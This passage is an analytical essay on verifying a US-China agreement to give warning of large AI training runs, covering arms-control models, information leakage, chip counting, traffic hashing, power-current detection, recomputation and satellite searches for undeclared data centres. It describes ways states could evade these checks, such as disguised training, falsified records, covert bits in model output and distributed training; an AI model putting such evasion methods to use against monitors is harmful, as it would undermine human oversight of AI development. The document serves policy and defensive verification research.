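Both governments should want the agreement if a surprise hurts the loser three times as much as it helps the winner, but only China should if the harm and benefit are equal. They would be roughly equal if the first country to make the advance stayed ahead for good, because one side's gain would be the other's loss. On these assumptions, a government that put its chance of making the advance first at even 51% would refuse. A cautious government might still accept, to avoid the risk of losing everything.

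Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that both countries want some warning. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks this complicates any talks. By Daley's reasoning, a close race could also help, since neither country can count on staying ahead. But it may also shorten a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how long a pause like the one in Plan A could hold, finds that the available time runs out faster when the two countries are more alike. A warning agreement might last longer than a pause because it doesn't require either country to hold back.

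### What proof of compliance gives away

Even if both governments want warning, they may not accept the checks. Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreeing to limits, yet states seldom agree. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors would learn too much. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain the lack of agreements, because a state could prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access. A workable deal has to be transparent enough to deter cheating without giving the checking side too large a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access does both.

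They work this out in a mathematical model. One part concerns a state that has promised not to arm and admits no inspectors, so the other side has only its own intelligence. In simplified notation, and ignoring the discount on future gains, the deal can hold if

[a + d × (1 − a)] × S ≥ a × W − k

Here *a* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by having a deal, and the checking side can use these savings to reward compliance. *W* is what a successful cheater wins, and *k* is what the attempt costs. The left-hand side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating.

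With a = 0.1, S = 2, W = 10 and k = 0.3, the deal holds if d is at least 0.28, so satellites and spies would have to catch a little over a quarter of unfinished efforts in each period. If they catch fewer, the state has to let inspectors in. But if a is 0.5, meaning the secret effort has a 50% chance of succeeding within a period, the right side rises to 4.7 while the left side cannot exceed 2, so even certain detection would come too late for the deal to hold. Governments can lower a by checking more often, which supports Daley's case for monitoring during a run.

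A warning agreement would change the other numbers in the model too. A country that cheated would gain less than under a cap, because it could have trained the same AI system openly and would gain only secrecy. But the agreement would also benefit both countries less, since they would keep racing, so a country would have less to lose by breaking it. The model alone can't show which effect is larger.

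Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical cases. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had something to hide. Iraq had concealed a weapons programme before, so outsiders could not easily tell these motives apart. The remaining suspicion contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how weak its forces were. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which foreign spies could count without inspections.

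### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart, and they are likely to see more unrelated secrets when the technology is more widely used.

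| Military and civilian uses | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to checking | Warships and aircraft: states relied on intelligence or limited access |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states accepted intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner of this table the "dead zone". The pattern is suggestive, though they assigned the ratings themselves and don't claim that technology alone decides whether states agree.

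AI chips seem to belong in the dead zone. Banks, hospitals, armies and intelligence agencies all use them, and an operator can switch a cluster from civilian to military work by loading different software. Daley is somewhat more hopeful about large training clusters, which outsiders can detect more easily. A warning agreement would also be easier to verify than a ban on military AI, because the secretariat would need to know the size of a run but not its purpose, just as a seismologist could measure a nuclear test without knowing which weapon it was for. But the same building may hold commercial, intelligence and military work, so inspectors could still learn about all three.

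### What a data centre's records would reveal

Daley lists several kinds of information that a monitor might request to check a declared run. The table shows how each could help and what else a rival might learn from it.

| Information | Use in checking a declaration | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Sets an upper limit on the computation | How much computing power the country could mobilise in a crisis |
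| How the chips are connected | Shows whether they could work on one large run | The cluster's bottlenecks |
| When the chips were busy | Shows whether there was time for an undeclared run | The pace of a laboratory's experiments and the reliability of its hardware |
| Network traffic | Helps to show whether many chips were training one model | How the laboratory organises its training |

Details that are harmless separately can also reveal secrets when combined. Suppose the monitor sees a burst of 2 terabytes each time the example cluster saves its work. If the software saves only the model's weights, at two bytes each, the model has a trillion parameters. By the rule of six, the declared 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP then implies about 52 trillion tokens of training data. The rival then knows how the developer divided its computation between model size and data, a choice that may have taken many experiments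 to get right.

Military secrets could leak in the same way. If a cloud company's commercial work drops from 100,000 chips to 60,000 during a crisis over Taiwan, a rival could guess that the armed forces have taken the other 40,000. It would also learn which buildings to watch or attack. A Chinese analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives such defence secrets as one reason neither country signed a declaration on military AI. He thinks they make any international rules extremely hard to verify.

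### Better analysis and confidential proofs

Better tools for analysing these records would help find an undeclared run. Daley argues that they would also help a rival extract secrets, especially by combining the records with satellite pictures, job advertisements, scientific papers and shipments of parts. A government can't know how much a future AI system will learn from the records it shares today. It may therefore assume the worst and share less, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance and more likely to demand access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can point to the same uncertainty and insist on a stricter standard of proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and so increases the fear of spying again. Daley concludes that technically stronger monitoring can make agreement harder.

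This can happen but isn't inevitable. Well-calibrated seismometers measured nuclear tests about as accurately as a cable beside the weapon, and revealed much less about the weapon. The effect of a new tool depends on whether it improves detection more than it exposes secrets.

An article in Lawfare argues that software can check compliance without exposing other information. Human inspectors remember whatever they see, but both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it keeps and sends only the information they agreed to share. In an AI agreement, such a program might read a cluster's full records inside the data centre and report only whether they contain an undeclared run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a basic version of this approach. They inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from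 more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other.

The partners in that demonstration wanted it to succeed, whereas a government hiding a training run would control the building and the computers, and could try to feed the program false records. The traffic recorder proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is still a schematic design. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited checking tasks, but says this work does not show that a whole agreement could withstand a hostile state.

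Even yes-or-no answers can leak information if the checker asks often enough. Daily answers about whether a cluster is running a large job would show when each run starts and ends. Daley's "filterability" requirement would have designers test for such leaks, limit how long the secretariat keeps data, and let the inspected country audit what happened to its information. These safeguards would not stop intelligence agencies from combining the official answers with what they learn elsewhere.

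### The case against arms control for AI

Some critics think that better instruments would make no difference. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue that governments are treating AI as a kind of weapon that they can count and cap. AI is instead a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal document in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector who counted the equipment would find nothing changed. (A note at the end of the article discloses that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, which the authors then edited.)

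Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would benefit if the treaty slowed everyone else. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and expertise. By the estimates they cite, this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years.

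Their argument about counting and capping is strong against a ban on particular uses of AI, but weaker against a duty to give warning. The secretariat would measure computation before the model existed, and wouldn't need to know whether anyone would later use the model for contracts or fraud. A warning agreement also wouldn't slow the United States down. Their argument about law is harder to answer. If American companies declared their runs honestly and Chinese companies did not, Beijing would receive warnings without giving any. The secretariat could discover this only if it knew where China's chips were.

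Dodge and Hochberg give reasons to doubt that it would. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. These cases would undermine an inventory of Chinese computing power, but they also weaken the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer, because both policies depend on knowing who has the chips.

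It is also unclear whether China is eager for limits. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. China has proposed its own international AI rules, so it may object mainly to limits designed by the United States.

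### Politics, technology and an expert exchange

Panda and McKeon accept that the available technology sometimes limited nuclear verification, but they consider politics the greater obstacle. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, argues by contrast that nuclear agreements became possible largely because engineers built the tools to check them, and that AI now needs similar tools. The history of nuclear test limits supports each view at different times. The limits of seismology helped to keep underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, but they don't explain the long delay in ratifying the 150-kiloton limit.

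Coe and Vaynman offer a way to reconcile these views. They argue that domestic opponents can block agreements because effective inspections usually do endanger secrets. If so, a tool that exposed less would also weaken the political opposition. Such a tool would not persuade a leader who expected to win the race, since that leader would object to giving any warning.

Panda and McKeon advise AI researchers to do the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and to assemble technical advisers. They propose an expert verification exchange and think nuclear weapons specialists and AI specialists should talk much more. Political conditions can change quickly. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center told the Los Angeles Times there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. By September, the two governments had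 agreed to hold a dialogue.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Its participants recently proposed a military hotline and human control over cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. These subjects are closer to crisis management than to checking a training run, but the contacts could help start an exchange on verification.

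*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends using the official talks for a modest exchange of technical practice instead of negotiating an arms control deal, with both senior officials and technical experts in each delegation. Such an exchange would be easier to start than a warning agreement, but sharing advice on cybersecurity would not by itself show whether either country could check the other's declarations.

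Daley suggests that laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies, government agencies and independent scientists test monitoring systems to measure what they detect, what they leak and how quickly they give warning. He cites the precedent of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so he recommends short rounds of tests, which individual countries or unofficial groups could begin on their own.

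Such tests should include the people who would carry out the inspections. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain rehearsed the monitored dismantling of a nuclear warhead, with one team playing the host and another the inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confusion and friction soon developed between the teams, although the countries were close allies.

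## Instruments for checking a declared data centre

Suppose a developer has given notice of the example run, which would use 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips over 90 days at a named site. Inspectors could count the chips, record the data that enters and leaves the building, measure the current the chips draw, and repeat a sample of the computation. Only counting chips is ready for use today. The other methods exist as designs, laboratory tests and small pilots, so an agreement signed soon would depend heavily on people inside the building.

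### Counting and sealing the chips

With eight chips to a server, the cluster fills 12,500 servers. If an inspector needs one minute for each, a team of ten could check them all in about 21 hours. The team would then install cameras and seals to make sure the declared chips stay where they are. The MIRI survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that governments could start such inspections immediately if they let each other's inspectors in.

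The count confirms the upper limit of 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the 90 days, but the visitors also learn from it how much computing power the site has. Seals are weak protection against a government with time and money. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that seals alone will soon be able to stop a capable state from tampering with equipment. He proposes that guards or cameras watch everyone who enters and every device they touch, and that inspectors open a random sample of the equipment.

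Inspectors could instead locate a chip without entering the building, though only roughly. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the message being sent must come from less than 150 kilometres away. But anyone who extracted the key could sign replies from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think this method needs better-protected chips, or a second processor beside each existing chip.

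### Recording the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that would give inspectors only fingerprints of a site's traffic, because the traffic itself would reveal customers' data and the owner's secrets. The device sits on the cables between the cluster and the outside world and passes each batch of data through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint, or hash. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can calculate the data from the hash. The operator stores the data and, if the inspectors later choose one of the hashes, has to produce data that matches it.

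The inspectors could still try to guess the data. A language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token and nothing unpredictable, an inspector could hash the whole vocabulary and look for the match. With a single specialised chip, an inspector could guess any sensible sequence of up to about seven tokens in less than a month. The designers therefore recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens or many network messages.

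Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Optical splitters copy the light in the fibres, so the operator can confirm that only hashes go to the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the operator hasn't altered the hashes. When the device needs a random number, each side supplies one and the device combines them. This design partly answers Friedman's objection about trust in monitoring hardware, although both sides would still have to inspect the wiring and guard the building.

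Storage would be cheap. For 100,000 chips serving customers at full speed, the designers estimate at most 200 million gigabytes of hashes a year for the inspectors and 1.26 billion gigabytes of data for the operator. At early 2026 prices, the operator's discs would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

Nobody has built the device yet. The designers simulated it in software, and the simulation handled about 39 million bits per second. A single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion, about 2,600 times as much. Programmable network hardware already records traffic at that speed, for instance at the German stock exchange. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

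A recorder at the boundary would capture little of the example run, because most of the data in a training run moves between the chips. The largest transfer to the outside may come at the end, when the developer takes out the finished model of about 2 terabytes. The recorder is therefore better at stopping someone from removing an undeclared model than at showing that nobody trained one. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* notes that engineers can also install taps inside a data centre. These would capture the training as it happened, but they would also record far more of the developer's secrets.

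Sites that declare only inference could accept a simpler control. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip and four bytes per token, a group needs to send out only about a megabyte per second. Sending a 2-terabyte update to the other groups at that speed would take 23 days, and a normal training run needs many thousands of updates. Developers can compress updates or exchange them less often, so the real slowdown would be smaller. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably set these limits with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing any code.

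### Measuring the current

A chip's power consumption changes with the work it does. A probe on the supply cable can measure this consumption without reading any data, and the measurements show when the chip is busy and roughly what kind of work it is doing.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reported a test on one Nvidia H200. Kimpson clamped a coil around the chip's supply cable and recorded the current about 200,000 times a second, for 23.4 hours in total, while the chip idled or ran a language model with 168 million parameters. The hypothetical declaration allowed inference and idling but prohibited training. Kimpson's software learned only from recordings of the permitted work and flagged any five-second window that looked different.

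He also tested five ways of disguising the training. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including those from disguised runs. When it monitored the chip continuously, it raised an alarm only if it flagged three windows out of five. It caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

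If each chip produced false alarms at this rate of one in 8.8 hours, inspectors monitoring 10,000 chips separately at a large site would receive about 1,100 false alarms an hour, or 27,000 a day. At ten minutes per alarm, about 190 people would have to be on duty day and night. The true rate is very uncertain, because most of the monitored hours were idle.

| Declared work | Hours monitored | False alarms | Alarms per hour on 10,000 chips | 95% upper bound |
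|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 8.35 | 1 | About 1,200 | About 6,000 |
| Inference | 0.475 | 0 | 0 | About 63,000 |

Half an hour without an alarm is too short to show that the method would work on a busy chip. Inspectors could probably ignore most isolated alarms, since a large training run needs many chips at once and would set off many alarms together. But this requires false alarms on different chips to be independent, which Kimpson could not test with one chip. A change in temperature or a software update might set off thousands of false alarms at once.

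The method also depends on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, which an inspector would notice. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recordings, the monitor could later miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recordings, much as seismologists needed reliable yields from the Soviet test site before they could interpret its signals. They would also have to run known training from time to time to confirm that the monitor still detected it. One recording session isn't enough, because in a rough check, a reference made on a single day flagged 29% of legitimate inference from other days.

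Software that learns from examples of training on other chips would avoid the need for these recordings. Kimpson cites two earlier studies that tried this. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97% accuracy from measurements of electrical current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip with readings from the chips' own sensors. The detection rate fell to between 43% and 88% for some disguises the software hadn't learned, though a second test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised their figure to at least 98%. When Kimpson applied their published method to his own recordings, one version caught every example of a disguise it hadn't learned but also labelled all prompt reading, a normal part of inference, as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one of the disguised runs completely.

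For the example run, Kimpson's method would be useful mainly before and after the declared 90 days, when the cluster is supposed to be idle or serving customers. During the run, training is the declared work, and Kimpson did not test whether the current could reveal a second training run hidden inside the first. He also didn't adjust his disguises to defeat his detector, as a government would. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

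### Repeating a sample of the work

Recomputation tests whether the developer did the declared training. During the run, the developer saves the model's state at short intervals and gives the inspectors a hash of each saved state, along with hashes of the code and data used between saves. The inspectors then randomly choose some of the segments between saves. For each one, a trusted cluster loads the state saved at the start, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the state saved at the end. The developer must hand over the hashes before learning which segments the inspectors will choose, because otherwise it could falsify only the segments they won't check.

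If a fraction p of the segments is false and the inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. The number of checks needed depends on the false share and hardly on the length of the run.

| False share of the segments | Computation concealed in the example run | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
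|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 |
| 1% | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 2,995 |

MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 0.3% of the example run, so inspectors would need about 930 checks for a 95% chance of finding a falsification of this size.

The computing needed to repeat segments depends on their length. A 90-day run lasts 129,600 minutes, so 300 one-minute segments make up 0.23% of it, or 500,000 chip-hours. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips, working as efficiently as the original cluster, would need 21 days to repeat them. It would need almost seven months for 2,995 checks, so the inspectors would want a larger cluster. Shorter segments take less computing to repeat but require more saved states. Saving 2 terabytes every minute would fill about 260 million gigabytes over the run, and the complete state of a model in training is several times larger than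 its parameters.

Fewer checks may be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya assumes that a government would want to keep any violation secret, since open cheating would end the agreement. Such a government won't cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds what it expects to gain. With 30 checks, inspectors would find a 1% falsification about a quarter of the time, which would deter cheating if the loss from being caught were more than four times the expected gain.

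However, running the same computation twice can give slightly different results even when no one cheats. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, rounding each time, it gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. The order of addition depends on the chip, software and batch size, and the small differences build up over a long training run.

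One solution is to accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers of commercial AI services that divides training and inference into blocks. Each check begins from the state recorded at the start of a block, so differences from earlier blocks don't accumulate. The software accepts results within the normal range of rounding error. Several machines can check different blocks at the same time.

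But a dishonest operator can also exploit a tolerance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports that, even with the best published checks on inference, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token a model writes. On 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer and the cluster runs at full capacity. The paper still ranks it as by far the largest remaining leak in the system it describes.

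The other solution is to remove the differences between runs. With the same chips, software and batch size, many inference systems already give results that are identical to the last bit. In 2026 DeepSeek released software for its V4 model that does this even when the batch size changes, reportedly with little loss of speed. Inspectors could then repeat the work on identical hardware or simulate the operator's chips in software, provided the operator had recorded exactly how it ran each job.

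Recomputation requires putting the developer's code, data and model on a trusted cluster, so inspectors who could see inside the cluster would see all of them. Cankaya would put the cluster in a guarded room with no connection to the outside. Machines from different suppliers would repeat the same work and compare results, and only an answer in an agreed form would leave the room. He also warns that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. Governments would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, because the agreement would soon collapse if they treated every one as cheating, and a cheat could always blame the equipment if they excused every one.

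According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), replaying saved states gives statistical assurance, not cryptographic proof. Zero-knowledge proofs could provide cryptographic proof by letting an operator show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the inputs or relying on a trusted cluster. They still require so much computation that Cankaya treats them as a backup plan in case they improve.

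Recomputation can't reveal chip time that the declaration leaves out, so inspectors also have to compare the declared work with the cluster's full capacity. They could also order the operator to wipe the chips' memory and prove that it had done so, since an undeclared model has to be stored somewhere. *Memory Wipes*, by the British hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes first experiments with H200 chips. Amodo estimates that wiping a system with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips takes about 24 hours, because discs are slow to write, but only about 43 minutes if the discs are left out. Doing the shorter wipe every day would take up 3% of the developer's computing time but leave the discs unchecked.

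### Reports from the chips themselves

AI chips could also report what they are running. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or change, and it can sign a statement about the code it has loaded. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, which companies use to protect data on rented computers. A chip that reliably reported its own work would leave less room for error than any external instrument, and the report wouldn't have to include the code or the data.

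But a checker would have to trust the manufacturer, and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an American one. A 2026 Oxford survey, which the traffic recorder's designers cite, found that no single test can give enough assurance that a capable state hasn't altered a chip during design or manufacture. Nobody can repair such an alteration once the chip is in use.

Estimates of readiness are less optimistic for training than for inference. For training, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that these reports still need research before governments could rely on them, and that the protected mode on current AI chips doesn't yet work across several chips at once, while the example run uses 100,000. For inference, *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years, because cloud providers already have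 much of the equipment. That estimate assumes a regulator checking companies under its own law, which is easier than verification between two hostile governments.

### The first pilots

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, a method for checking inference despite small numerical differences. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the pilot as work in progress and gives no results. Amodo also supplied the chip and the measuring equipment for Kimpson's test.

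A second pilot, by the start-up Lucid Computing, is meant to test how well such systems withstand attack. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company is fitting instruments to two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute that uses them for its own work. The system has to verify where the servers are, whether their use matches a signed list of jobs, and which model they have loaded. A small computer inside the cluster compares the instruments' readings and issues a signed receipt, without storing the traffic.

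The institute's testers write their own attack plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the institute and Lucid have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. The project is to last 18 months, and the launch announcement contains no results. Lucid wants the system to detect any unauthorised move of the chips and any traffic above an approved level, and to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%.

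On the example run, a 10% error would be 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 31 times MIRI's cap. Power readings that accurate could expose a developer who had doubled the size of a run, but inspectors would need recomputation to find anything much smaller. Lucid also says its system isn't ready for a treaty. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to sixteen chips undeclared, and Lucid calls the step from two servers to 100,000 chips unsolved. The hardest parts are the number of devices and making sure that each one has been installed correctly. None of these instruments would detect chips at an undeclared site, which satellites and intelligence services would have to find.

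Amodo also keeps a progress report on the whole field. According to Lucid's summary, researchers have made significant progress on recomputation algorithms, but work on securing the trusted servers, checking the installation of network taps and auditing physical security is not on track. Attack tests of recomputation haven't started.

### How long the tools would take

Three surveys from 2024 and 2025 agree that governments could not yet reliably check what a rival's data centres compute. They differ on what could be used first, and some cover timing in more detail than others.

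| Survey | What governments could use now | What needs more work | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford) | Checks on agreements to pool resources, and some agreements to share chips or knowledge | Checks on rules for data-centre computation | Possible within a few years; "yes" after five years of serious effort |
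| Scher and Thiergart (MIRI) | Visits to count chips and install cameras | Most other methods | Years of research; under two years to design and test one device for existing chips |
| Baker and colleagues (RAND) | Interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence | Chip features, network taps and power sensors | Depends on progress with a list of research problems |

Part of the difference arises because the surveys address different tasks. Harack and colleagues are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that developers can train a model across many scattered sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty covers even secret military uses of AI. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work on thousands of chips, so the methods wouldn't have to cover small sites. The Oxford plan needs special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres, plus a separate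 data centre that both sides have verified and can use for confidential checks.

The 2026 experiments support a slightly more hopeful view of power measurement. Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying a chip's work from power measurements would probably be difficult against a determined state, but might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Kimpson tried a similar approach on one chip, using recordings of the permitted work, and it succeeded. He didn't test whether it works against a state that adapts its methods to the detector, which is the harder part of the problem.

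Cankaya wants a system that governments could install in weeks or months, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. These design goals cover installation but not the research that has to come first. Astral Codex Ten estimates that building the tools would take one to two years. Lucid has set aside 18 months to build and attack a system on sixteen chips, so that estimate looks too short unless governments pay for several such projects at once.

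## Finding undeclared data centres and scattered training

How hard an undeclared data centre is to find depends mostly on its size. Suppose a state secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's order, in six months. At the speed used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one chip performs about 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in 180 days, so the run needs

10²⁶ / (6.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 16,000 chips

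Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, allow about 1 kilowatt for each H100, and Scher and Thiergart allow about 1.2. At those rates, the site would draw 16 to 19 megawatts (MW) around the clock, about the same as 17,000 American homes.

### Satellites, aircraft and electricity records

A site of that size would probably be visible from space if nobody had tried to hide it. The equipment that removes heat from the chips makes a data centre look different from a warehouse. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of the rest.

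Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. They rely on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres. The software found every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. The true limit could therefore be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also be able to detect smaller facilities than one researcher can with public data.

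Infrared cameras can detect a data centre's heat, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers difficult to mask. Aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across and view buildings from the side, but they too see only the outside, and a government can close its airspace. A treaty could guarantee access. Harack and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which legalised unarmed reconnaissance flights over its members' territory.

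Electricity records are another clue, because most businesses use far less power at night, while an AI data centre draws nearly the same amount all day. A power company would notice a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines produce similar ones. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. A small cluster drawing 100 kW would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

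The table applies these estimates to three sizes of site and shows how long each would need for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and for one at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100s | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a small building | 9½ months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 29 days |
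| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 9½ months |

Satellites could therefore help to enforce a cap of 10²⁶ but not one of 10²⁴. The same is true of the higher and lower limits in other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would set the limit ten times higher. Satellites have a fair chance of finding clusters above either limit. But *A Narrow Path* would also require licences for clusters above about 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* for those above about 1,000. A building housing an unlicensed cluster of either size would look like any other commercial building.

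These limits assume that the owner has not tried to hide the data centre. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could entirely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

The site needed for a given capability also shrinks every year. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. With the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency used earlier, the power needed falls by a factor of 4.8 a year. A site matching the 16 MW example would fall below 10 MW in less than four months, and below 1 MW after

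log(16) / log(4.8) ≈ 1.8 years

Electricity data may be more useful for testing a state's list of sites than for searching a map for undeclared ones. Harack and colleagues suggest that the state could enter its grid data into a secure computer, the checker could enter its estimates from satellites and intelligence, and the computer would report only discrepancies that matter to the agreement. Even so, the checker might work out the layout of the grid by choosing its estimates carefully, and the state might discover what the checker's satellites can see. American negotiators similarly worried that complaining about encrypted Soviet telemetry could reveal what the United States was able to intercept.

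### Training spread over many sites

A state could also split the training run among several buildings. Chips training one model normally have to combine their results after every step, so developers place them close together and connect them with very fast links. Distributed training reduces this communication, for instance by having each group of chips train separately for many steps before the groups combine their results.

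Google had trained its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models across several data centres by 2024, so a frontier run can extend beyond one building. Outside estimates for one Gemini model range from 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips in all. But Google had large sites and a fast private network between them. Scher and Thiergart found substantial progress in training over slower connections, though in much smaller academic experiments. They expected the methods to work at large scale too, but had not reviewed the research thoroughly.

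Later surveys mostly plan for distributed training to work. Harack and colleagues (2025) made this one of their pessimistic assumptions, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expected training over slow connections to make any fixed limit harder to enforce. Neither survey shows that anyone could run a frontier-sized training job across dozens of small sites today.

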